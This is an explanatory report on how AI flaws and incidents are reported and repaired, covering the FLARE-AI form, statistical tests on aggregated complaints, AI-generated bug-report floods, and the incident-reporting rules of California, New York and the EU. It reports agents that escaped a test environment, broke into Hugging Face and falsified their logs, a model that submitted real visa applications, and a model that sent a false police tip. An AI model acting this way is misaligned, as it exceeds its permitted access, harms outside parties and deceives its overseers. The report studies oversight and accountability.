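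"Claude" can mean any of several models, each with its own versions and modes, such as one that reasons for longer before answering. People use these models on Anthropic's website, through its API (which lets other companies' software use a model), or inside products such as the code editor Cursor. A product may add its own instructions or run an older version, so the same question can get a bad answer in one place and a good one in another.

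The access route mattered in August 2025, when Anthropic's routing error was far more common on Amazon's cloud service than on Google's. An engineer who tried to reproduce an Amazon customer's complaint on Google's service would almost certainly have found nothing wrong.

Details missing from a report can multiply an engineer's work. In an invented example, a model has three versions in use, two modes and four access routes, which makes 24 combinations. A fault appears in only one combination, once in 20 runs. As with the route planner, the engineer needs 59 runs of that combination to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault. If the report doesn't say which combination the user had, she may need to run all 24 combinations 59 times each, for a total of 1,416 runs.

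Most of the forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box. Someone might write "the latest version" there, which becomes wrong with the next update. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they also need the user's location, because their legal duties differ between countries. Many users don't know the version, so if all these fields were compulsory, some would give up or guess. FLARE-AI lets them choose "unknown", so the engineer at least knows not to rely on the answer.

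### How FLARE-AI works

The form has eight steps and opens with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves real or synthetic child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the form stops and directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities.

The other two answers determine the type of report and which questions follow. Suppose a chatbot recommends far too much of a medicine for a child, and a pharmacist notices before anyone takes it. Nobody has been harmed and no attacker is involved, so the report counts as a *hazard*, a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. The form omits questions about an attacker's aims or resources. If the child had taken the medicine and fallen ill, the form would include questions about the harm.

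The reporter then identifies the system, picks the kinds of harm from a list, and describes what happened. The form shows the chosen system's usage policies so the reporter can check which ones the flaw may breach. Six fields are required, and someone with more time can fill in up to 30, including steps to reproduce the flaw and a session identifier that lets the developer find the conversation in its logs.

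At the end, FLARE-AI produces a machine-readable file with a standard label for each piece of information. A recipient's software can sort these reports by model or type of harm without anyone retyping them, and can convert them to its own database's format. The reporter can download the file and send it herself, in which case FLARE-AI keeps no copy. She can also choose from dozens of developers, security bodies and databases, some of which FLARE-AI suggests based on her answers, and FLARE-AI sends them the report through an API or an official email address.

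The sample report that Longpre and colleagues include lists the system as "OpenAI (ChatGPT, API, Playground)", which combines three access routes in one label. An engineer has to search the free text to find which route the reporter used. Separate menus for the product and the access route would be an easy improvement.

### One flaw, three developers

A researcher who finds a flaw shared by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI may want to report it to all three companies. The survey gives the number of fields on each company's form, as checked between July 2025 and January 2026.

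| Form | Required fields | All fields | Accepts anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google's AI bounty | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | 4 | 7 | No |
| All three together | 17–18 | 26–39 | |
| FLARE-AI, sent to all three | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

HackerOne, like Bugcrowd, runs reporting programmes for other companies. With the shared form, the researcher fills in 6 required fields instead of 17 or 18. If she also wants to tell the CERT Coordination Center and the AI Incident Database, their current forms add 20 required fields, for a total of 37 or 38, while the shared form would still require 6.

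Filling in every field saves a researcher much less work, because FLARE-AI's full version is nearly as long as the three developers' forms combined, but it collects 22 kinds of information, compared with 10 to 12 on each of theirs. The minimum report could also end up saving no work if all three developers write back with questions. The greater benefit may be that the researcher no longer has to find three forms and study three sets of rules.

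### Easier reporting, but no evidence of faster repair

Some of the security researchers consulted tested early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had already found. Testers were unsure what a "real-world" incident was, so reporters now state whether harm has already occurred. The heading "policy violations" seemed to imply that the reporter had done something wrong, so it is now "potential policy violations". Academics pointed out that sycophancy can look minor in one conversation but do serious damage across millions of them, so the form now has separate ratings for harm to individuals and harm to society.

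These changes are sensible, but the paper gives no figures for how long testers took, how many gave up, or whether they would have found the existing forms slower. Longpre and colleagues leave the effects on reporting rates, triage and coordination to future research. Some evidence therefore suggests that the form is easier to use, but none yet shows that developers repair flaws faster because of it. Researchers could test this by sending half of a set of newly found flaws through FLARE-AI and half through the existing channels, then counting the days until developers confirm and repair each one.

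Longpre and colleagues cite a 2010 study of ordinary software by Arora and others, which found that disclosing flaws made companies release repairs much sooner. This finding supports telling developers about flaws, but not using any particular reporting form.

The CERT Coordination Center, MITRE, the AI Incident Database, the OECD, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and the three developers in the example helped develop FLARE-AI. Several of them have committed to receiving reports through it, which is valuable because a shared form is useless if nobody reads the reports. But this commitment doesn't oblige them to investigate the reports, and developers still control the remedy and the check.

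Recipients will be able to send status updates back to the reporter, which could help with the reply unless the report is anonymous.

The form has other limits. Most of the experts consulted came from North America and Europe, and smaller developers may lack the staff to connect their systems to it. Longpre and colleagues also warn that attackers would value a collection of unrepaired flaws. FLARE-AI reduces that risk by not storing reports, but every additional recipient still holds a copy. The form also doesn't produce the reports that some new laws require companies to file.

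### What many reports can show together

A single report, however good the form, cannot establish some faults, such as a loan algorithm rejecting one group of applicants unusually often. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes collecting reports from everyone affected by one system and analysing them together as they arrive. The version for ICML, a machine learning conference, states the recommendation in its title, *Mechanisms for Aggregated Individual Reporting Should be Established for Post-Deployment Evaluation*.

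Their proposal also requires the organisation running the scheme to decide what it will do if the reports reveal a pattern. A developer could go back to an earlier version, a hospital could restrict a tool, and a charity could take its evidence to a court or newspaper. Developers have the most data and can make the repair themselves, but they can also ignore an embarrassing result. An outside body has less reason to hide one, but has to persuade someone else to act.

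Bug bounties and most flaw reports work differently, because the recipient tries to resolve each report separately. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau handles complaints about banks similarly. It passes each one to the bank concerned, which must respond but can answer every customer without fixing the cause of their complaints. Academics have found troubling patterns in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation prompted by such patterns.

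The American system for reporting vaccine side effects is used to look for patterns. A single case of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after a COVID-19 vaccination proves little, because people also get myocarditis for other reasons. An unusual number of cases among young men revealed the risk.

Dai and colleagues suggest that likes and reposts on X in April 2025 gave OpenAI a rough indication of how many people were complaining about ChatGPT's sycophancy. But people are more likely to repost faults that are funny or shocking and fit in a screenshot. If a chatbot gets the timing of a medicine slightly wrong for a few patients, the error is unlikely to go viral.

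### Testing whether a group reports too often

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, a companion study by Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), gives a statistical test for whether a group suffers more harm than average. The test compares the group's share of reports with its share of the people using the system.

Suppose a group makes up 20% of a bank's loan applicants but sends 35% of the complaints about unfair rejection. It is over-represented by a factor of 0.35 ÷ 0.20 = 1.75. Perhaps its members are just quicker to complain. Let *b* be the largest plausible value for how many reports the group sends per real case of harm, relative to applicants in general. Then

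*relative risk ≥ (share of reports ÷ share of applicants) ÷ b*

If *b* is 1.25, the group's risk of harm is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

That calculation works only when there are enough reports to rule out luck. If only 20 people have complained and 7 of them belong to the group, its share is also 35%, but a group that normally sends 20% of complaints would reach 7 or more about 9% of the time. An analyst who checks several groups every morning would soon get a false alarm.

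To avoid this, one of the study's methods treats the analysis as a series of bets. The analyst first sets a threshold of 20% × 1.25 = 25%, the largest share of complaints the group could send without suffering more harm than average. The group's score starts at 1. In this simplified version, each complaint from the group multiplies the score by 1.6, and each complaint from anyone else multiplies it by 0.8. If the group sends exactly 25% of complaints, the average multiplier is 0.25 × 1.6 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 1, so the bets produce no gain on average.

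The alarm level depends on how many groups the analyst watches. With five groups and a 5% limit on the chance of any false alarm, the level is 5 ÷ 0.05 = 100. If the group sends 20 of the first 40 complaints, its score is 1.6²⁰ × 0.8²⁰ ≈ 139, which is enough to raise an alarm. If it sends only 10 of the 40, its score is about 0.14. The analyst can check after every complaint without exceeding the 5% limit. In the full method, the bet sizes adapt as reports arrive.

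Dai and colleagues ran three versions of the test on the real sequence of vaccine reports, looking for groups with more than twice their expected share. The tests would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 69 reports of myocarditis, between 22 February and 28 March 2021. That is early, but someone would first have had to suspect myocarditis.

Harm was harder to detect in lending. Using data on 183,000 rejected applicants at three large lenders, the researchers simulated who would complain and looked for harm to people with healthy finances. The betting method needed an average of 403 to 638 complaints, depending on who complained, to flag a group with more than 1.2 times its expected share of complaints. When the threshold was 1.8 times, it usually needed thousands. The flagged groups did face a higher risk, but because the complaints were simulated, the study can't show whether enough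 people would file them.

Nobody can work out *b* from the reports alone. In one simulation where the applicants with the weakest finances were the most likely to complain, some groups sent up to 2.7 times as many reports per real case of harm as the average, far more than the 1.25 assumed above. An independent check of a random sample of applicants would give a better estimate of *b* than a guess.

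The test also can't detect a fault that affects everybody equally, such as ChatGPT's flattery, because no group would be over-represented. To detect that kind of fault, an analyst would need to compare the total number of reports with the normal number.

People could game this system too. In the small example, ten complaints in a row from the group would raise the score from 1 to 110 and set off the alarm. Someone with a chatbot could invent that many in a few minutes. Dai and colleagues acknowledge the danger and compare it to review bombing, in which crowds post hostile reviews to lower a product's rating.

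### When reports overwhelm the people who read them

Easier reporting can make things worse if the recipients can't keep up. On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bug bounty, which covers projects such as the programming language Go. Google said that automated submissions had risen sharply and that the vast majority were "not valid" (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). It has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

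Google had first tried demanding stronger proof. It began in March because some AI-generated reports contained made-up ways to trigger a flaw, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). It closed the channel just over six months later.

This bounty covers ordinary software, whose flaws an engineer can often confirm by running code. Checking a claim about an AI model usually takes longer, so a similar volume of reports about models could be even harder to handle.

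Closing the channel also turns away people with good reports. Google still accepts some of them through its cloud programme and suggests other routes, but researchers have to find the right one. A flood of submissions can hide good reports even while a channel stays open. At Apple, AI-written submissions hid a macOS flaw worth $200,000, according to *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw* (Leong, 2026).

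Better reports don't necessarily reduce a maintainer's workload. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free program for transferring data that has perhaps thirty billion installations. The project ended its bug bounty in January 2026 because so many reports were worthless. By spring it was receiving more reports than ever. In *The pressure* (2026), quoted by Willison, Stenberg writes that security reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, or more than one a day, and that their quality was "way higher than ever before". He was working longer hours than he ever had.

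About 15% to 16% of the reports described a confirmed vulnerability, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*. Stenberg (2026) says about 43% were "just a bug". In one batch of 45 findings from an AI tool, 36 were ordinary bugs. One finding recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

Stenberg explains in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) that each report takes hours or days to assess, although the repair is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem. His weekly report for 11 April 2026 lists seven vulnerability reports, one of them confirmed. If assessing a report takes five hours on average, a team receiving seven a week would spend 35 hours, nearly a full-time job, to find about one real vulnerability.

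A single report may be worth the effort of reviewing it. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that curl brought its October 2026 release forward by a few weeks after one report revealed a "rather significant flaw". The release was also due to fix 21 less serious flaws.

FLARE-AI could make a flood of reports worse by sending each one to many recipients. If someone takes a few minutes to send a false report to 30 organisations and each spends an hour on it, the organisations lose 30 hours in total. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that people could abuse the sending function unless it has proper access controls.

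### Ways to limit the flood

When curl began asking people who submitted reports whether they had used AI, they answered honestly for three or four reports and then stopped, according to LWN. Bans failed because a banned user could open a new account the next day, and public shaming helped only a little. Nor does AI use reliably identify bad reports, since many of curl's best reports now come from people using AI.

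Requiring proof is more promising. According to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*, Google now prefers short reports containing only a *reproducer*, meaning code or a file that triggers the bug, and whatever else its staff need to confirm the problem. Staff can test a reproducer without reading pages of confident explanation, regardless of who or what wrote it. But a reproducer doesn't show whether the bug is a security problem, and Stenberg finds AI tools still weak at judging that.

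Flaws in AI models need a different sort of proof, because a single bad answer may never happen again. Reporters could give the number of times they tried a prompt and the number of times it failed. An engineer who reads "six failures in 100 attempts on this version" knows how many runs to allow for. FLARE-AI has an optional field for these figures. Organisers of a 2024 exercise at the hacking conference DEF CON asked participants for statistically valid reports on a model and had an independent panel settle disputes.

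Paying less for reports might discourage people who send rubbish hoping for a reward. It is hard to tell whether this worked for curl, since AI tools improved at about the same time as the bounty ended. Stenberg, who posts as bagder (2026), was asked why the reports had become so much better and said that his project had changed nothing and "the tooling changed". Companies could also pay for repairs instead of reports. Google already does this through its Patch Rewards Program, and curl's reports rarely come with a fix. Proposed repairs would still need careful review, since they can be faulty, like the recommendation that would have made curl less secure.

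Security researchers who tried FLARE-AI suggested software that recognises near-identical reports, so that staff investigate each flaw once. The number of duplicates could also help show how common a flaw is, but only if the reporters found it independently. Stenberg's project gets duplicates because several people run the same AI tools on the same code. Ten of those reports are no better evidence of how common a flaw is than one. Anyone combining reports from the public would therefore need to know whether a user came across the flaw during normal use or found it by running a program to search for flaws.

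A shared form could also limit how widely new reporters can send their reports. Someone without a record of confirmed flaws might have to send their first few reports to a coordinator, such as the CERT Coordination Center, which would pass on the ones it could reproduce. After that, the reporter could write directly to every affected developer. The coordinator would need more staff, and urgent reports from newcomers would need a faster route. Anonymous reporters couldn't build a record, so all their reports would have to go through the coordinator.

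## Incident reporting laws: the 2026 Hugging Face breach as a test

A developer can ignore a voluntary flaw report, even if the reporting form is well designed. Several new laws go further and require AI companies to report serious incidents to a public authority. An accident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 showed how much those laws left out.

AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Hugging Face announced the intrusion first and suspected an AI agent. On 21 July OpenAI said two of its models were responsible, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*.

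The system was still being tested, so it had no users to override it or complain. But the breach is a fair test of the reporting rules, because California's law covers a developer's internal use of its models and the harm fell on an outside company. It was also an easier case than most faults in deployed systems, since nobody disputed that it had happened and OpenAI itself called it "unprecedented". Reporting rules that miss this case are unlikely to catch less obvious faults, such as a chatbot occasionally getting a dose wrong.

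### Why California did not require a report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to *frontier developers*, meaning those who train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must report a *critical safety incident* to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The text, which the legal database AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds:

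- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. A catastrophe here means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

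No public account of the breach mentions an injury or damage anywhere near $1 billion, so deception is the only remaining ground for requiring a report. METR, a research organisation that OpenAI allowed to investigate, found that the agents had falsified parts of their activity logs. OpenAI was testing the agents' cybersecurity skills, so it probably did not design the test to provoke deception. The deception would also have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which the law gives no way to measure.

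State officials decided that the law didn't cover the breach. Jonathan Snow, of the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local. METR's findings came out later that month. The office told Mission Local that the law wasn't meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. Neither statement explains why the deception category didn't apply.

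The office is right that reporting every intrusion at every AI company would be a nuisance. But in this case the AI carried out the intrusion, and the law's preamble lists AI-enabled hacking and loss of control among the dangers it is meant to address. The definition mostly covers incidents in which someone has been hurt, so it leaves out near misses, as some support desks do.

Even a report that met the threshold might not have led to a repair. The state's form has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use. The office must review developers' reports, but the reporting rules don't require developers to find or fix the cause, and they don't require the office to check any fix.

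SB 53 does create an indirect duty to make repairs. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including how they respond to critical safety incidents, and must follow it. A company that promised a repair in its plan and didn't make it would break the law. However, *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

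Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his stricter bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. This claim is hard to test, but the bill would also have required annual outside audits, which could have included checking repairs.

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which once opposed SB 53, asked California in August to extend it to models in training or evaluation. The proposal covers conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That description fits the Hugging Face breach almost exactly, but the proposal would not cover an agent that causes trouble without breaking into anything.

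### What the EU required

OpenAI did notify EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. They must also report possible corrective measures, which California law doesn't require.

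Under a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, a developer should report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the problem, and file a final report within 60 days after that. This is a form of follow-up, though the developer writes every report itself.

It is unclear whether OpenAI had to notify anyone. The AI Act generally exempts testing before a model goes on the market, so the company may have done more than the law required. The AI Office also could not yet have punished it for staying silent. The duty to report had applied since August 2025, but the office's enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*), twelve days after OpenAI's announcement. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model, and require its developer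 to change or withdraw it.

GovAI points out that the EU rules still don't require an independent investigation. The rules also don't require developers to share what they learn with each other. The AI Office can check a repair but doesn't have to.

OpenAI set the terms for the only independent report on the breach, by the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research. They could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. According to Mission Local, they also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had repaired the problem.

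That omission matters because, before the breach, OpenAI had overlooked or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports this, drawing on OpenAI's own technical report. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, but a company that didn't respond to its own warnings shouldn't be the only judge of its repair. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation, and the researchers' agreement doesn't limit what he can ask.

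### A hospital under the EU's high-risk rules

The AI Act has a much fuller procedure for *high-risk* systems, meaning those used for certain sensitive purposes or built into products that already need safety approval. It connects the organisation using a system to the developer and a public authority, and requires a remedy. The four main articles are 26 (deployers), 72 (monitoring), 73 (serious incidents) and 20 (corrective action).

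In this invented example, set in January 2028, a hospital's emergency department uses software that ranks waiting patients by urgency. The Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use. The software ranks a man with chest pain near the bottom of the queue, and he has a heart attack in the waiting room. He survives with lasting heart damage. A nurse tells the hospital's safety officer that the software had ignored his symptoms.

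Serious harm to someone's health counts as a *serious incident* if the system led to it, directly or indirectly. Under Article 26, the hospital must immediately tell the developer (which the Act calls the "provider"), and then any importer or distributor and the national market surveillance authority, which polices product safety. The hospital must also stop using the software if it has reason to think that using it as instructed puts patients at risk. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months, so engineers can examine them.

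The provider must then make its own report to the authority under Article 73. It must report as soon as it establishes a link between the software and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and within 15 days. The limit is ten days if the patient dies, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider that doesn't have all the facts can send an incomplete report first.

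The 15 days can start when the hospital becomes aware of the incident. If the safety officer takes nine days to contact the provider, the provider may have only six left.

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has told the authority, it must not change the software in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the cause. This rule protects the investigation, since an engineer who rewrites the ranking overnight might make the original fault impossible to reproduce. In the meantime, the hospital can protect patients by turning the software off and having nurses do triage again.

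If the software breaches the Act's requirements, the provider must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it under Article 20, and inform the hospitals that use it. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the provider's notification.

These rules cover nearly every step from capture to remedy, but they are weaker on checking that the remedy worked. None of the four articles requires anyone to test the corrected software on cases like this man's, or to report the result by a certain date. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the software performs throughout its life, which should reveal whether the fault comes back. The authority can also evaluate the software and order further action. A careful authority would ask how the corrected version ranks past patients with similar symptoms, but a less careful one might accept a letter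 describing the update.

The provider must tell the hospital about the correction, but nobody has to tell the nurse.

Suppose instead that the nurse sees the man's ranking, overrides it and gets him treated in time. Because he suffers no serious harm, the 15-day deadline doesn't apply to this near miss. The hospital must contact the provider and the authority only if it has reason to think that the software presents a risk, and it will have no such reason unless someone reads the override and realises what it means. If the hospital collects override comments as the Boston hospitals once did, with nobody assigned to read them, the law won't get the near miss reported.

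### Which EU duties apply now

Most of these duties have not started. The EU amended the AI Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment postponed the high-risk rules for stand-alone systems, such as the triage software, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the rules for AI built into regulated products now apply from 2 August 2028. The postponement is partly meant to give companies time to get the technical standards they need to comply.

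Articles 20 and 26 are in the postponed chapter on high-risk systems. Articles 72 and 73 are in a later chapter but apply only to high-risk systems. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, describes the whole legal framework for these systems as postponed, so Articles 72 and 73 probably have little practical effect before the postponed chapter's new dates. The date for the reporting duty for general-purpose models has not changed. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

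A hospital may still have a way to report AI faults today. Software that helps diagnose or treat patients often counts as a medical device, and EU law already requires makers of such devices to report serious incidents. To avoid duplicate reports, the AI Act's incident rules will cover these devices only when an incident breaches laws protecting fundamental rights. The triage example therefore assumes that the software isn't a medical device, and a real hospital would need to check this before it had anything to report.

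### Three sets of rules compared

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its text (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) defines a critical safety incident the same way as California's law, so it probably wouldn't have covered the Hugging Face breach either. The most obvious difference is the deadline for reporting an incident, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley.

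| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| What counts | Death or injury from loss of control or misused weights; a catastrophe; dangerous deception of the developer | The same | Serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights |
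| Who reports | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ calculations | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Developers of models with "systemic risk", normally those trained with over 10²⁵ calculations |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| How fast | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code |
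| Must a repair follow? | Only if the developer's own plan promises one | Only if the developer's own plan promises one | Reports must cover possible corrective measures, and the Commission can demand some |
| Must an outsider check the repair? | No | No | No |

In both states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Illinois also has a frontier AI law with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

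New York may be able to close part of the gap without passing another law. The RAISE Act allows the new office to consider requiring information after a critical safety incident. The office could ask developers what they changed and how they tested the change. Large developers must pay the office's running costs.

### October 2026: visa applications and federal guidance

In mid-September, no federal law generally required AI companies to disclose dangerous behaviour that hadn't yet caused concrete harm, as Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state has a law on leaks of personal data. But a company that saw alarming behaviour in a test might have no clear duty to tell anyone. House members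 introduced a bill on frontier AI, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The bill's full title includes independent evaluation and reporting.

In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department in May and August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live website and submitted that instead. The department processed none of the applications and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

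The White House's new Super Intelligence Force then told AI developers to report incidents with their models immediately and to repair any harm quickly, as Hoefer describes. A few days later, at its first formal meeting, it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the reporting process. The next day, NIST issued voluntary guidance with the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA on incidents that happen while developers train or test advanced agents.

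The new guidance defines a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and so compromises the limits or safeguards its operator set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if an attacker's planted instructions caused the behaviour. The visa applications and the Hugging Face breach both seem to fit this definition. The visa applications would almost certainly not count under California's definition, because they hurt nobody and public accounts don't suggest that the model was deceiving Anthropic.

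The guidance also covers near misses, which it defines as events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. It recommends that developers preserve evidence, keep logs that agents can't tamper with, find the root cause, and strengthen controls before restarting the system. The Austin school district similarly wanted Waymo to fix its problem before further use. But the practices are voluntary, and the developer decides when its controls are strong enough.

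Another episode disclosed by Anthropic shows the limits of short reporting deadlines. In July, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay. Most of it passed before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip, and reporting deadlines usually start only once a company knows of an incident or has good reason to suspect one.

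If a developer takes 60 days to notice an incident and then uses all the time the law allows, its report arrives on day 75 under California's rules and day 63 under New York's. Halving the time to detection would save 30 days, compared with the 12 saved by New York's shorter deadline. For agents under test, an automatic alarm could speed up detection by flagging any contact with a live website that isn't on an approved list.

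### GovAI's repair plans

GovAI makes seven recommendations, and most of them address something that went wrong in the Hugging Face case:

- Require developers to report near misses. OpenAI's earlier warning signs might then have reached a regulator before the breach.
- Cover models in training, in evaluation and in internal use.
- Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Investigators could then examine the repair whether or not the developer wanted them to.
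- Make it easier to trace an agent to the company running it. Hugging Face suspected an AI agent before OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility.
- Specify which data developers must preserve.
- Test *safe harbours*, which give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly.
- Require developers to make plans to fix failures, follow up to make sure they carry them out, and spread the lessons across the industry.

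Earlier reports might not have prevented the breach. Even if OpenAI had reported the irregular activity in May, SB 53's reporting rules would have given California's emergency office no power to stop the tests. Reporting might have helped inside OpenAI, because somebody would have had to write down what had happened and what the company was doing about it.

Repair plans are the most valuable of these proposals, because the others mainly produce more and better reports. A good plan would name the cause, the change, the person responsible, the deadline and the test of whether the change worked. The regulator should then ask for the test results. Asking only whether the developer had installed a fix wouldn't show whether it worked, and progress reports on vehicle recalls have the same weakness.

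The test also needs to include enough runs, as with the route planner's one-in-twenty fault. If agents crossed a boundary in one of every 500 runs before the repair, for example, the developer would need about 1,500 runs without a crossing to be reasonably sure that the repair had worked.

Even 1,500 clean runs may not be enough if the agents behave better when they detect a test. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that models trained by reinforcement learning have an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise this. The follow-up should therefore also use evidence the agents can't alter, such as network records kept on a separate machine. It would also help if the regulator chose an independent tester, since a developer that picks its own tester can limit what the tester examines.

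The case for sharing lessons is unusually strong here. After OpenAI's announcement, other developers looked for similar incidents and quickly found some they hadn't previously discovered or disclosed. Constantin reports that Anthropic and Meta made theirs public within days. A confidential report to a government office would not have prompted other companies to look.

### Smaller developers and open models

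SB 53 is meant to avoid burdening smaller companies whose models are behind the frontier, so it encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving less powerful models. New York's law requires any developer above the training threshold to report, but its penalties for failing to report apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

Matias and Zhang, of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, argue that the amount of computing used to train an AI agent is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. They would instead consider how independently the agent acts, where people use it and which tools it can control. A small model that can move money from a company's bank account may need closer watching than a larger one that only answers questions. By early 2026, developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents, many of which supported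 finance and business operations.

Developers of *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run, usually can't see what happens on other people's computers, so they can't report incidents there. University of Toronto researchers showed in June 2026 that such models could power a self-spreading computer worm. Matias and Zhang cite this work and want incident reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including the companies that build agents from these models and the organisations that use them.

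The EU's high-risk rules already do some of this. According to Mills, a deployer that substantially modifies an AI system or repurposes it for a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties. Once the postponed rules apply, a hospital that turned an open model into its own triage tool would have to investigate incidents and correct the tool itself. The hospital can see the fault, but it may not employ anyone who can repair it.

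Repairing every copy of an open model is also harder, because the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make people install it. A public warning would often be more useful than a confidential report, unless it also told attackers how to exploit the flaw. Reporting laws should still cover open models, because a law that covers only the largest developers would miss many of the places where AI agents work.

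### Cost, legal exposure and too many reports

Before SB 53 became law, Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association called its disclosure and reporting mandates "vague" and said they would create "a new layer of operational burdens", according to Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025). In Europe, Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that postponing those demands delays the problem without solving it.

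The complaint about vagueness is fair, because a company shouldn't need lawyers to work out whether its agents' deception showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". The law should define incidents more clearly, which would also help regulators. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that experts had no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. The cost argument is weaker for the reports themselves, since California's short form takes little effort to fill in. A company whose agents have broken into another company ought to pay for an investigation anyway.

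Different rules in every state would raise costs without making repairs more likely. California and New York both let their offices accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of their own, but so far the federal practices are voluntary.

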